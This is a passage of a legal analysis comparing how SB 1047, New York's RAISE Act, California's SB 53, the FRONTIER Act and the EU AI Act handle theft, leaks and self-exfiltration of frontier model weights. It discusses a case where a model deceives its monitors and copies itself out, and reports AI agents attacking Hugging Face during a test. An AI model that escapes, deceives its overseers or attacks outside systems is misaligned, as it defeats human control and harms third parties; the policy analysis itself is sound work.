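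A thief will often fine-tune a stolen copy to remove its refusals, and the final text appears to contain a drafting error in how it treats such copies. It counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a copy that someone fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars. The June version had no such cost condition. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the sponsors' side wanted to keep people who fine-tune at low cost from becoming "developers". The drafters probably added the condition to the definition of derivatives by mistake. A court could avoid the absurd result by treating the altered copy as still a covered model, since its original training was above the threshold.

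Under SB 1047, a person who spent enough on fine-tuning stolen weights would have become the developer of a new covered model. But the bill defines a "person" as an individual, company or other nongovernmental organization, so a foreign state that did the same would not have had a developer's legal duties.

### Harm from storage, and the duty to report

The bill covered only harms that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of a model caused or materially enabled. By implication, it covered harm made possible by poor storage. If a gang stole weights from a badly guarded server and used them to bring down a power grid, the developer couldn't escape the bill by arguing that it had never released the model. The separate listing of "storage" and "release" is also mild evidence that the drafters saw theft as a storage failure.

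To hold a developer liable for a crime committed with its model, the state still had to show that the developer had violated one of the duties and that the model had made a material difference. Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, gives the example of a bad actor who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, in which case the original developer would not have enabled the harm.

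The bill's reporting duty was simpler. It required developers to report the theft, misappropriation, inadvertent release or escape of model weights, or unauthorized access to them, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no one had been injured. Developers had 72 hours to report after learning of the incident, or after learning enough to reasonably believe that it had happened.

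However, the word "demonstrably" is a problem for untested models, because a developer that has not measured what its model can do may truthfully say that it cannot demonstrate any increase in risk. The April and June 5 drafts avoided this problem by making theft of a covered model's weights reportable in itself, unless the developer had already certified that the model lacked hazardous capabilities. Under the final text, the less a developer knew about its model, the better its excuse for not reporting, though that excuse would look bad later if the model turned out to be dangerous.

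### What a violation would have cost

Only the attorney general could sue under Section 22606. The civil penalty for a first violation was up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. For a later violation, it was up to 30 percent. If a model took $300 million of computing to train, the maximum was $30 million for the first violation and $90 million for a later one. The March 2024 version applied the same percentages to all development costs except labor, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024).

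The penalty would have applied to poor security only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, harm to property, or "theft or misappropriation of property", or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Calvin presents this limit as one of the August concessions to companies that feared premature enforcement. The attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction against a developer whose security was poor but had not yet failed, subject to the usual requirements for an injunction.

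The bill's wording could be read to make theft of the weights itself the "theft of property" that allows the penalty. Weights are valuable property, the bill elsewhere refers to their "theft" and "misappropriation", and a violation of the security duty can cause their theft. On this reading, the state could seek $30 million from the developer in the example as soon as someone stole the weights, without waiting for an attack.

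The drafting history is evidence against the literal reading. The June 5 draft lists theft of property, alongside bodily harm, among the things a dangerous model might do. A later version, quoted in *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, allowed some court orders only for a "covered model that has caused" such harms, again including theft. The final text changed the subject of the sentence from the model to the violation, which makes the literal reading possible, but probably nobody intended that reading. It would also be strange to list a company's loss of its own files among injuries to other people.

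The state might not have needed this argument. A stolen model that can help someone build a weapon is fairly clearly an imminent threat to public safety. If the model was untested, the attorney general would have had to prove the danger, but experts could test the developer's own copy after the theft. Whether the penalty was available would depend on the result. If the same security flaw led to the theft of a harmless model, the developer might face no penalty, unless a court accepted the literal reading of "theft".

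### The dispute over state attackers

Critics objected that the security duty was impossible to meet. *A Major Flaw in SP1047* argues that no one can keep a patient and dedicated adversary out of a network, because both software and people can be exploited. The essay adds that the bill's audit requirement would create a new way in, since few people at an AI company would hesitate to open an attachment from its auditor. It also argues that the makers of the security software would escape responsibility, because their standard contracts disclaim it.

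Commenters on the essay replied that the duty was to have appropriate protections, and that a company with them would not be in violation merely because an attacker got through. They also doubted that large AI companies had to accept standard contracts, since they can negotiate terms and buy insurance.

The commenters were right about the text, and the final version is clearer than the one the essay quotes, whose security duty lacked the word "reasonable". Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, also reads the bill as requiring protections "reasonably designed" to prevent access. In August the drafters replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" elsewhere in the bill, and Calvin explains reasonable care as what a reasonable person would have done in the same situation. Neither the security duty nor the reasonable care standard imposes strict liability.

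The essay's better point, made in a reply to commenters, is that investigators will almost certainly blame the AI company after a break-in. Most precautions look inadequate in hindsight because some control would always have stopped the particular attack. The bill offered a partial defense by requiring courts, when judging reasonable care, to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. These factors were not conclusive, but they would have helped a company that kept good records and was no worse than its rivals. The comparison with rivals is not very demanding, however, if the whole industry is weak.

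Naming advanced persistent threats still mattered, because a security plan that ignored such attackers would have been hard to defend. Without the clause, a developer might have argued that it only needed to guard against ordinary criminals and could not be expected to plan for a foreign intelligence service. The clause required the developer to prepare for these attackers, but not to succeed in stopping them.

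### The four cases under SB 1047

In Case A, where a state steals the weights, a developer that took every reasonable precaution met its security duty. It didn't breach the assessment duty either, because a secret theft doesn't put anything into public use. It had to report the theft within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Failing to make a required report would have broken the law, but a penalty would require that failure itself to cause harm or create an imminent threat.

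In **Case B**, the misconfiguration, the developer probably breached the security duty, because reasonable protections include controls on who can make a folder of weights public. Of the cases, this is also the most likely to involve a breach of the assessment duty. If a court accepted that the employee's change made the model available for foreseeably public use, the developer would have released an untested model, and would also have violated the prohibition if the risk was unreasonable. Finding a breach of the assessment duty might have raised the penalty if the court treated the untested release as a second violation, but the state could have won on the security breach alone.

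Under SB 1047, **Case C (the trusted recipient)** comes out differently than under the FRONTIER Act, which exempts a copy handed over mainly for evaluation. SB 1047 mentions evaluation only in the trigger about *using* a model, so the trigger about making it available has no such exception. A developer that gave untested weights to a careful laboratory under strict conditions was not in breach, since public use was not foreseeable. A developer that emailed them to a long list of volunteers probably was, even on the voluntary-act reading, because it chose to hand them over and could foresee that public use was likely.

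In **Case D, self-exfiltration,** the deletion of "escape" from the security duty weakens the state's position most. The state would have had to rely on the catch-all duty in (a)(8) or on a failure to follow the protocol. A copy running unnoticed on a rented server is not in public use, so the assessment duty would not have applied unless the company had already put the model to work internally. If the company had done so without the assessment, it would have been in violation before the model escaped. It would have had to report the escape on the same condition as a theft, and the shutdown duty would no longer have covered the escaped copy.

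## New York's RAISE Act and the laws that share its wording

New York has enacted two versions of its RAISE Act, and they treat leaks differently. The first, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. On March 27, 2026, she signed an amendment that replaced the entire text with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which closely follows California's SB 53 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Summaries of the act from 2025 therefore describe duties that have since been repealed.

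### "Foreseeably available" in the 2025 text

Under the 2025 text, a developer deployed a frontier model if it used the model or made it "foreseeably available to one or more third parties". Training, developing or evaluating the model did not count. Before deploying, a large developer had to implement and publish a safety and security protocol, put safeguards in place, and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage.

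New York's trigger suits the fault reading better than SB 1047's "foreseeably public" use does. "Foreseeably" qualified "available", and one third party was enough, so a foreign intelligence service could have counted as that party even if it kept the stolen weights secret. The word is also hard to explain if only deliberate sharing was a deployment, because a company that gives a customer access knows that the customer has it. "Foreseeably available" fits weights on a badly secured server much better.

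The developer's best reply is that deployment still required the developer to *make* the model available. On this view, "foreseeably" was meant to cover indirect sharing, such as when a company sends a partner an unlisted download link and can guess that the partner will pass it on. The ban on dangerous deployments also seems to have been written for deliberate decisions to deploy, since the developer had to work out beforehand whether deploying would create an unreasonable risk.

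But the voluntary-act reading would have left a gap in the 2025 text that SB 1047 did not have. SB 1047 required adequate security before training began. New York instead required the protocol to describe reasonable protections against unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors", and the protocol was due only before deployment. If theft was not deployment, a company that had just trained its first frontier model could have left the weights unprotected until shortly before launch. Under the fault reading, a theft made possible by that carelessness would itself have been a deployment without a protocol. The gap was limited because internal use already counted as deployment, and a developer with an earlier model on the market already had a protocol, which had to cover the frontier models under its control.

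The New York State Assembly's drafters put a fault test that would cover thieves in the definition of critical harm. Harm by "an intervening human actor" counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, the actor's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design, security or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. A regulator could cite this clause as evidence that the legislature meant to hold developers responsible for careless storage. A developer could answer that the legislature knew how to write such a test and left it out of the definition of "deploy". Both arguments are fair, but a court is unlikely to have to choose between them because the text is gone.

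### What the amendment left of the release trigger

The 2026 text defines "deploy" almost exactly as the FRONTIER Act does, as making a model available to a third party. The definition no longer includes the word "foreseeably" or covers internal use, and the ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk is gone. The remaining requirement is a transparency report, due before or at deployment, in which a large developer summarizes its risk assessments and their results.

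The deletion of "foreseeably" is weak evidence that New York wanted to change the law, although courts often draw that inference when a legislature deletes a word. New York replaced the whole article, and the word may have disappeared only because California's version lacks it. The rest of the New York State Senate's text is better evidence of whether a theft counts as a release. The transparency report must state the model's release date and intended uses, which a company can only do for a launch it has planned. Large developers must also explain how they protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorized "transfer by internal or external parties". Under that wording, a theft is an unauthorized transfer of unreleased weights. If it were also a release, the weights would stop being unreleased as soon as the thief had them, and the developer would no longer need to protect its remaining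 copies, which the legislature cannot have intended.

So the voluntary-act reading is clearly better for theft. The case of the open folder is less certain, because the definition is not expressly limited to making a model available on purpose. The legislature's statement of intent mentions "due care" in proportion to "foreseeable risks", but a statement of intent creates no duties.

### Thefts that nobody has to report

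Under the 2025 text, the theft, inadvertent release or escape of weights was a reportable safety incident only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A developer that had not tested its model could have exploited that wording in the same way as SB 1047's "demonstrably". The 2026 text sets a much higher threshold, counting unauthorized access to weights, or their exfiltration, as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

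Suppose thieves copy an untested model in March, and the developer finds out within the hour. It does not have to report the theft to New York at that point. In September a gang uses the model to disable a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft is now a critical safety incident, and the developer must report it within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has occurred. But a stolen copy runs without the developer's monitoring, so the developer may never learn that its model was involved, and the report could come six months after the theft or not at all.

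The New York State Senate's text also sets a 24-hour deadline for a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But until a stolen model has hurt someone, the theft is not a critical safety incident, however imminent the danger, so the deadline does not apply. Financial losses will rarely make a theft reportable, because they count only as harm from a "catastrophic risk", which for property means more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

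Some condition is defensible, because "unauthorized access" could include a curious employee who opens the wrong folder, and a state office doesn't need to hear about every such event. But the legislature could have applied the injury condition to access alone and left it off exfiltration, since the authorities can prepare for an attack only if they hear about the theft first.

New York may be able to fix this without another statute. The act sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, and large developers must send it summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. The office may therefore know something about an unreleased model before anyone steals it. The act also lets the office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", a power it could use to ask for notice of any exfiltration. Developers would object that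 the legislature chose the injury condition and that an agency can't remove it by rule.

### Liability for breaking one's own framework

A leak is most likely to put a developer in breach of the 2026 text through the developer's own frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer, meaning one with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes "in detail" how it secures unreleased weights. If the company doesn't follow its framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty, even if the lapse hurt no one and the company never released the model.

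How easily the attorney general would win depends on what the company wrote in its framework. Suppose two developers each lose a model through an open folder. The first developer's framework requires two named managers to approve any change in who can read the weights, so the state only has to show that one employee made the change alone. The second's says that the company applies "security measures appropriate to the risk". The state then has to prove that the measures were inappropriate, which means a dispute between experts over evidence that the company mostly holds. The developer that made the more specific promise is easier to penalize, even if its security was better overall, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the commitments in future frameworks vague.

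A vague framework is also risky for the developer. Failing to publish a compliant framework is a violation, so one with a single sentence on weight security may break the law before any theft. But the act doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and it lets companies redact what they need to for their cybersecurity. They must justify each redaction and keep the full text for five years, so the attorney general can at least demand it in an investigation. A company that publishes a precise promise and ignores it may also have made a misleading statement about its compliance, which is a separate violation unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith.

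A developer can also weaken its promises, but it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore drop an expensive control weeks before outsiders find out, although it could not do so retroactively after a theft.

Some leaks fall outside this route. The act defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model, so the promise may not cover a half-trained copy. The route also leaves out start-ups that have raised billions but sell little. They must publish a basic transparency report when they deploy a model, and they must report critical safety incidents. But they do not need a framework, and the section on penalties applies only to large frontier developers.

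The amendment cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. These sums are small beside the cost of training a frontier model and may do little to increase spending on security. The 2025 text expressly allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction, but the 2026 text's section on violations mentions only penalties.

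### California's SB 53 in its first year

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review, although some provisions start a year later. It defines "deploy" as New York does, and its frameworks must also cover unreleased weights. It has the same injury condition, as Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) explains, but allows 15 days to report instead of New York's 72 hours. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

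California has one tool that New York's act lacks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, large developers must provide a channel through which certain employees can anonymously report serious dangers or violations of California's act. An engineer at the company can see things an outsider can't, such as whether it really requires two approvals to open a folder of weights.

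The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, as Forlini (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The accusation concerns OpenAI's safety framework, not its weight security. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6, and GPT-6 Astra without giving any tiers. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that older framework doesn't cover loss of control.

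The Midas Project could make this accusation because OpenAI's promise was specific and anyone could check it against published documents. If OpenAI had promised only to "consider relevant risks", there would have been little to accuse it of. Promises about weight security are much harder to check from outside, so a similar complaint would probably need a leak, a whistleblower or a subpoena. OpenAI's answer also raises the question of which document binds a company that has several. A developer might keep strict security rules in an internal manual and publish looser ones. The attorney general could respond that the statute defines a framework as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, which seems to include the manual.

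California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, but the suit's caption does not cite SB 53. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that endangers the public at large. It alleges, among other things, that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", which is close to what SB 53 penalizes. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

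The older laws appeal to the state because of the remedies they offer. Boone reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, whereas the penalty for breaking a framework is capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53's reporting rule would also have been an awkward basis for a case, because a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the incident injured nobody, as far as is known. The rule has a separate category for models that deceive their developers, but a company can argue that it doesn't apply to events during a test.

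The complaint also suggests how hard it would be to prove that a company broke its security promises. The California Attorney General's Office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer learns of an incident is of limited use if the developer isn't watching closely, and a copied file is even easier to miss than an attack.

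### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act would close several of these gaps. Its sponsors introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and in early September it was still pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Later that month, Saxena reported that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

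Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, any exfiltration of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident, even if it leads to no injury. Every frontier developer, large or small, must report one within 72 hours of having reason to believe it occurred. Because the bill's $1 million penalty applies to each day of a violation, a developer that hides a theft for 60 days past the deadline could owe $60 million. In New York, the same developer would owe nothing unless the theft had led to an injury, and then at most $1 million for a first violation.

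The daily penalty also applies to a large developer that breaks its framework. The bill does more than the state laws to prevent vague frameworks. An Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for them by regulation, including for weight security. Each large developer would also have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its framework, and the audit could find a lapse before a thief does.

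The U.S. House of Representatives' bill also requires independent verification organizations, licensed by the government, for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, while the verifier judges whether those promises are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier must consider internal use as well as release, and it reports at least every six months. The Under Secretary can demand an extra assessment after a critical safety incident such as a theft.

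The bill penalizes very large developers for obstructing the verifier, missing filings or misrepresenting facts, but a bad assessment alone carries no fine. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Such an order could make a company stop work on a model until it fixes its security, but could not affect a copy that a foreign government already has.

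The bill would also bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting, where it specifically mentions exfiltration of weights. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte), Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, presents uniform national standards as a main advantage of the bill. The bill would probably block New York's and California's reporting rules, though a court would first have to decide what "new" means. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and enforce the federal duties.

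Weight security is not on that list. On a literal reading, a state law that required adequate protection of weights, as SB 1047 did, would survive because it is not about disclosure, auditing or reporting. The states' power to penalize a company for ignoring its published framework might survive on the same argument, but the duty to follow the framework is so closely tied to transparency that a court could easily rule the other way. Generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers would remain, which should include the ones in California's suit against OpenAI.

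| | RAISE Act, 2025 text | RAISE Act, 2026 text | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release trigger | Using the model or making it "foreseeably available" | Making it available to a third party | Making it available to a third party | Making it available to a third party |
| When a theft of weights is reportable | If it demonstrates an increased risk of critical harm | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
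| Deadline for the report | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Status | Repealed | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force | Bill |

### The four cases under these laws

In Case A, where a foreign state steals model weights from a careful developer, the 2026 text and SB 53 require almost nothing of the developer. It has not deployed the model and has kept to its framework. Unless the theft leads to an injury, it need not tell New York or California that a foreign government has an untested model. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have to report the theft within 72 hours. A careful developer could still be in breach if its framework promised a result. A company imposes strict liability on itself if it writes that it *will prevent* state attackers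 from obtaining its weights, but not if it promises to "take measures designed to prevent" this.

The open folder of Case B probably breaches the framework, if the framework contains anything definite about access. The state could also argue that the company deployed the model without a transparency report by making the weights available to third parties who copied them. If that argument succeeded in New York, the deployment might count as a second violation, with a fine of up to $3 million. The 2025 text would have made the argument considerably easier and the fine ten times as high. Under the FRONTIER Act, a folder that stayed open for 12 days could cost the company $12 million for the breach of the framework alone, even if nobody found it.

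In Case C, an outside tester posts the weights. All of these laws exempt access for evaluation, so giving the tester the weights was not a deployment, and the posting was the tester's act. The developer's compliance depends on whether it followed its own rules for sharing weights, since New York's framework duty covers unauthorized transfers by "external parties". The FRONTIER Act would give more outsiders access to a developer's systems, because it requires auditors and verifiers. It would let companies require auditors to work on company premises and copy nothing. But a licensed verifier would be immune from nearly all claims for losses from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed, apparently even if its own carelessness caused the leak.

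The 2026 text handles Case D, in which the model copies itself out, best. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model in internal use will circumvent oversight. The New York State Senate's text also makes one kind of escape reportable without an injury. The model must have used deception to subvert the developer's controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If no one was injured, the developer would therefore have to report a model that deceived its monitors and copied itself out, but not a spy agency's theft of the same model or an escape that involved no deception.

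The FRONTIER Act would require a report of any loss of control, but its list of required framework contents has no item on models that circumvent oversight, only a general one on securing weights. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on containment because of the Hugging Face attack.

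## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes a weight security duty directly, whereas New York and California regulate weight security through promises that a developer writes for itself. The Act also carries much larger fines. Its strictest rules apply to general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

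### Whether a theft puts a model on the market

The Act's release obligations begin when a developer places a model on the market, which Article 3 defines as first making it available on the Union market. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free. A theft fits this definition badly because the developer does not supply the weights, and the thief may keep them on a server outside the Union.

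The Commission's Blue Guide, a handbook on EU product rules, supports the same conclusion. It says that making a product available requires an offer or agreement between at least two people to transfer ownership, possession or another property right, after the manufacturing stage. A developer whose weights are stolen has not agreed to transfer anything to the thief, and if it hasn't tested the model, it has arguably not finished making it. The guide covers physical products such as toys and machines, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply it to AI models.

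The word "first" creates another problem for the outcome reading. Suppose thieves copy the weights in April and the developer launches the model in June. If the theft was the first making available, the launch was the second, so it did not place the model on the market. The developer's pre-release duties would have been due on the day of the theft, and the launch would not trigger them.

Mistakes by the developer's own staff are harder to classify. The Commission gives uploading a model to a public repository for direct download as an example of placing it on the market. An employee who uploads the wrong file to the company's public page has done that, and users can't tell the mistake from a deliberate release. An open folder on the company's own servers is different, because the company hasn't offered it to anyone. The definition of placing on the market also has no word like "foreseeably"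 to support the fault reading.

A developer may have placed a model on the market before anyone outside the company gets it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects people's rights in the Union. A company that relies on a new model to run its customer service may therefore have to meet the pre-release duties months before launch, much as it would have under SB 1047. This fits poorly with the Act's definition, which is based on supply, because a company that uses its own model supplies it to nobody. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

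### Who becomes the provider of a leaked model

Suppose a gang obtains leaked weights and sells access to European customers. The model is now on the Union market, but its provider is unclear. The Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has it developed, *and* places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Read literally, this covers neither the original company, which did not place the model on the market, nor the gang, which did not develop it.

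The gang might become a provider by modifying the model. The European Commission treats a modifier as the provider of the new version if the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of either amount. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, could still argue that removing the refusals significantly changes the systemic risk, however little computing that took. That argument seems right under the Commission's own test, which concerns the effect of a change and uses computing only as a proxy.

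Another rule in the guidelines may fit better. It covers a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which then builds it into a product for the European market. The developer is normally the model's provider, but the other company is the provider if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the Union. A developer that kept its weights secret has excluded the Union market about as clearly as anyone could. By analogy, a start-up that sells a chatbot built on leaked weights would be the provider and would owe the duties in Article 55. The analogy is imperfect because the rule is written for developers that chose to supply their model to somebody.

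These rules will do little about criminals, who are unlikely to comply. They probably also don't cover an activist who posts the weights for free, because the Act covers free supply only in the course of a commercial activity. Under the Blue Guide, whether an activity is commercial depends on factors such as how regularly someone supplies products and what they intend. The original developer benefits, because someone else's sale of the weights doesn't mean that the developer placed the model on the market.

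### A security duty that may start before launch

Article 55(1)(d) requires an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for the model and its physical infrastructure. Recital 115, part of the Act's preamble, lists what that protection should take into account, including "accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases", cyberattacks and model theft. Recitals don't create duties, but courts use them to interpret the articles. This one shows that lawmakers considered leaks and treated them as security failures. Like the EU directive on contained microbes, it uses the word "release" for events that the developer never authorized, but it doesn't connect those events to the release trigger.

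The GDPR's requirement of "appropriate" security is similar to the requirement of "adequate" security, so the Court of Justice's ruling on the Bulgarian tax agency suggests that a leak alone would not prove that the developer's security was inadequate. It is less clear whether the developer would have to prove that its security was adequate, because that part of the ruling depended on the GDPR's principle of accountability.

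A bigger difficulty is that the duty to protect a model may not cover an untested one. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, a model still in testing is not yet a general-purpose AI model, and its developer is not yet a provider. The duty would begin only when the model is placed on the market, so it would not apply to a theft during testing.

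The European Commission takes a different view. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general abilities, and the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout. Recital 115 also calls for security "along the entire model lifecycle". Before that run starts, developers should estimate the computing they will need. If the estimate passes 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. It would be odd to require notice so early if the developer could then leave the weights unprotected until launch.

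A middle position is that the duty applies only once the developer places the model on the market, but then also covers the model's earlier development. If a company was careless in April and launched the model in June, the AI Office could fine it for that carelessness. But if the company cancelled the launch because of the theft, it would never become a provider and so would never have owed the duty. The Commission's view avoids that result and fits the recital better, although the definition is a real obstacle to it.

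The obstacle is smaller for new versions of existing models. The Commission treats everything a developer builds on one pre-training run as the same model, whether the developer does the work before or after launch. If a company is testing an upgrade to a model that Europeans already use, the model is already on the market, so the company can no longer rely on the exclusion for research done before that point. The doubt mainly concerns models from a new pre-training run, whose abilities are also the hardest to predict without tests.

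### What the code asks of a developer

The *Code of Practice* (2025) gives "adequate" a more definite meaning. Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Under Commitment 6, a developer that signs the code must protect its models and their infrastructure throughout the entire lifecycle, well enough that the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" are acceptable. Because the standard is acceptable risk, a developer whose weights leak has not automatically broken the commitment.

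Each developer sets a Security Goal, which states the attackers its security should stop. The goal is similar to the promise in an American framework, except that the code sets a minimum. The goal must at least cover a group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, though AI hacking tools may already have made that benchmark too low. It must also cover insiders. The code classes accidental leakage as an insider threat, so a developer has to plan for staff mistakes as well as disloyalty.

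A foreign intelligence service is well above that minimum. The developer must add such attackers to its goal if it expects them, given what its models can do. SB 1047 named advanced persistent threats, which left developers less room to decide that no state would be interested. Still, a company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to explain why it didn't expect foreign intelligence services to target it.

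Appendix 4 of the code lists the protective measures, several of them specifically for unreleased weights:

- The developer keeps a registry of every device and location that holds a copy.
- It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit.
- It uses confidential computing where feasible. This is hardware that isolates the weights even while a chip is running the model, which makes them harder to copy for an administrator or an intruder who controls the server.
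- It vets people who could get access to the weights.
- It has outsiders review its security.

A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, but the list still makes enforcement easier than in New York, where much depends on how precisely a company wrote its own framework. An investigator can ask to see the registry, and if there isn't one, the developer has to show what it did instead.

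The code also requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody was hurt. The Act is narrower because it defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious harm to property. A secret theft may therefore be reportable only because the developer signed the code. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) raises a similar worry about incidents in testing, arguing that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack but may not require reports of future incidents. Developers have less reason to fear reporting because, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

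### When the code's security commitment ends

Commitment 6 of the *Code of Practice* doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download. It also ends when the developer securely deletes the model's parameters, which include its weights, or when the parameters "are made publicly available for download". Both limits presumably exist because security achieves little when an attacker can get the same model, or a better one, for free.

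If a thief secretly takes the weights, the commitment continues because the public still can't download them. If the thief posts them on a popular site, the commitment appears to end under the clause's literal wording, which does not specify who must make the weights available. The outcome reading works better here than it does for a release trigger, because the clause is about what remains to protect rather than what the developer did. Even if the commitment ends, the developer remains answerable for any breach that led to the leak.

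Partial leaks are harder to handle. Suppose someone posts a version of the weights from halfway through training. If that version counts as the same model as the finished one, as the Commission's guidelines suggest, then on a literal reading the leak would end the commitment to protect the finished model, even though the leaked version is weaker. The AI Office would surely reject that reading, and the code gives it a basis to do so, because signatories agree to interpret their commitments in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The same principle should apply when a hosting site removes a leaked file after an hour. A few people have the file, but most attackers still don't, so protecting the remaining copies is worthwhile.

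One developer's leak could also free its rivals from Commitment 6. Suppose company A's best model leaks and spreads widely, and company B has a slightly weaker model. Taken literally, the commitment no longer covers B's model, even though B has published nothing and A never agreed to publish its own. This makes some sense, because a criminal who wants B's model can now download a better one.

That reasoning holds only if A's model is better in every way that matters. If A's model is better at programming but B's is better at virology, stealing B's model would still increase the risk. The clause refers to "capabilities" in general and doesn't specify how to compare models with different strengths. Given the code's purpose, B should be able to claim the exemption only if its model is weaker in all the capabilities that create systemic risk.

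B would need evidence for that, which makes the exemption hard to use for an untested model. Under SB 1047, a developer that hadn't measured its model had a better excuse for not reporting a theft, but here it can't show that its model is inferior. B may also need to test A's model, and running a rival's stolen weights would risk a lawsuit over trade secrets. If A's model was untested when it leaked, there may be no published results to use instead.

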